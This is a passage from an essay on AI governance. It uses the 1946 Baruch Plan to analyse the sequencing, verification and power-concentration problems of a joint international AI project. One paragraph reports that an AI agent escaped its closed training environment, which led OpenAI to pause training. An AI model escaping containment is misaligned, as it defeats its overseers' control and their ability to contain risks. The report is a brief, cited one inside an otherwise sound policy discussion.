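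Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it offers concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings about approaches likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Her review probably under-represents people who consider the comparison useless, because it included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. Her argument still holds for warnings, which can be sound even when the technologies differ, but it gives less support to copying an institution. Many of the works she reviewed expressed doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could monitor software as the IAEA monitors nuclear material.

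### A two-state agreement, stage by stage

The 1946 dispute over sequencing applies to AI with surprisingly few changes. Suppose that one country, the leader, is twelve months ahead of another, the follower, and they agree that eventually only a joint facility will train models above a certain limit. The table follows Baruch's order, with disclosure first and the leader's main concession near the end.

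| Stage | Leader reveals and risks | Follower reveals and risks | If the agreement collapses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both declare their chips and data centres and admit inspectors | Reveals sites that are partly known already | Reveals how far behind it is and which sites an enemy would attack | Leader keeps its lead and knows more about its rival |
| 2. Both stop national training above the limit | Risks losing ground if the follower has a hidden site | Risks remaining in second place | Lead is unchanged if both complied |
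| 3. Both send chips and researchers to the joint facility | Reveals its training methods | Gives up scarce chips, perhaps to a foreign host | Host can keep the chips, and follower keeps what its researchers learned |
| 4. Both hand over their best weights | Gives up most of its lead for good | Reveals a less capable model | The two are nearly equal |
| 5. Both delete their national copies | Cannot be sure that the follower has complied | Cannot be sure that the leader has complied | Either may still have a copy |

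The follower takes the larger risk in the first two stages and the leader in the next two. A suspicious follower would expect the leader to withdraw after stage 2, keeping its lead and a map of its rival's data centres. This is the "hidden veto" that Zaidi and Dafoe saw in Baruch's plan.

Gromyko's sequence would put a halt before inspection. If the leader stopped for six months while the follower secretly continued at the leader's former pace, the lead would shrink from twelve months to six. If inspectors missed only a hidden site with a quarter of the follower's capacity, the lead would shrink by about a month and a half, assuming that progress is proportional to computing power. Neither side can reliably estimate these losses in advance, so the leader would want inspection first and the follower would want the halt first.

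Stage 5 is harder to verify than anything in the 1946 plans. Inspectors can weigh fissile material and compare it with a plant's records, but they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of a file. This problem may shrink with time, because a hidden model loses much of its value once the joint facility has trained better ones, unlike a hidden bomb, which becomes more valuable when everyone else has disarmed. The partners could therefore tolerate some doubt if the project moved ahead quickly, but many supporters of a joint project want to avoid that.

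Two proposals from late 2026 would change the order or the incentives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The pause resembles a concession that Washington never offered in 1946, to halt bomb production while the Soviet Union disclosed its uranium. Lifland was replying to Amodei, who rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

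Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, relies more on pressure. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual deal. He also expects China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. In 2025, according to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues drew a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, warning that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

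Under Lifland's pause, the follower would gain something before it disclosed anything, and the leader would give up some months of its lead. With trade pressure, the leader gives up less at first, but the follower may become convinced that the agreement is a way to keep it behind. Either approach would still have to offer the follower a believable path to equality, which comes only at stage 4 in the table. The two countries could bring part of that stage forward by sharing older models early, much as Eisenhower hoped that small deposits of fissile material would build trust at little risk.

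### Objections to a shared project

A single project would concentrate a great deal of power. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition helps prevent this. Guerreschi, who supports a global treaty, concedes that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that ended in an authoritarian dystopia. Other countries would also have little say in a project run by a few advanced states. Chesterman cites a United Nations study of prominent AI governance initiatives that found the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

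Supporters can reply that a handful of companies already hold much of this power and answer mainly to their owners. Governments could also require unanimity for the most dangerous decisions, as the Urenco partners do for exports of technology. That would prevent one member from openly using the project against the others, but it would not prevent a host country from seizing it. A careless member could also use its veto to protect itself. The 1946 remedy of confining the monopoly to dangerous work is less effective with AI, because the dangerous models may also be the most useful.

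A single project also means that one mistake could affect every member, with no rival there to notice it. But several competing projects create more chances for an accident. If five developers each had a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below that figure, and it might well be, since the project would have less reason to hurry. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment, and said the competitive disadvantage was real.

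The calculation assumes that careful management can keep the risk low. Altman and Brockman are less confident about the most capable systems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that shares its makers' aims, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. International ownership would reduce that danger only if the owners were more willing than competing companies to stop. Miotti's ban would not depend on the owners' judgement.

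Negotiations could also speed up the race they are meant to end. If a country's influence in the project depended on how advanced it was when the agreement was signed, every government would have a reason to advance faster before then. The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership seems to have increased interest in enrichment in a similar way after 2006.

Negotiators could weaken this incentive by basing votes and benefits on population, financial contributions or where each country stood on a set date before the talks began. The leader would probably object to using population, and a follower that was catching up would probably object to using the earlier date. A pause during the talks would address the problem more directly, but only if each side could tell that the other was observing it. Some inspection would therefore have to begin before the treaty authorizing it was agreed.
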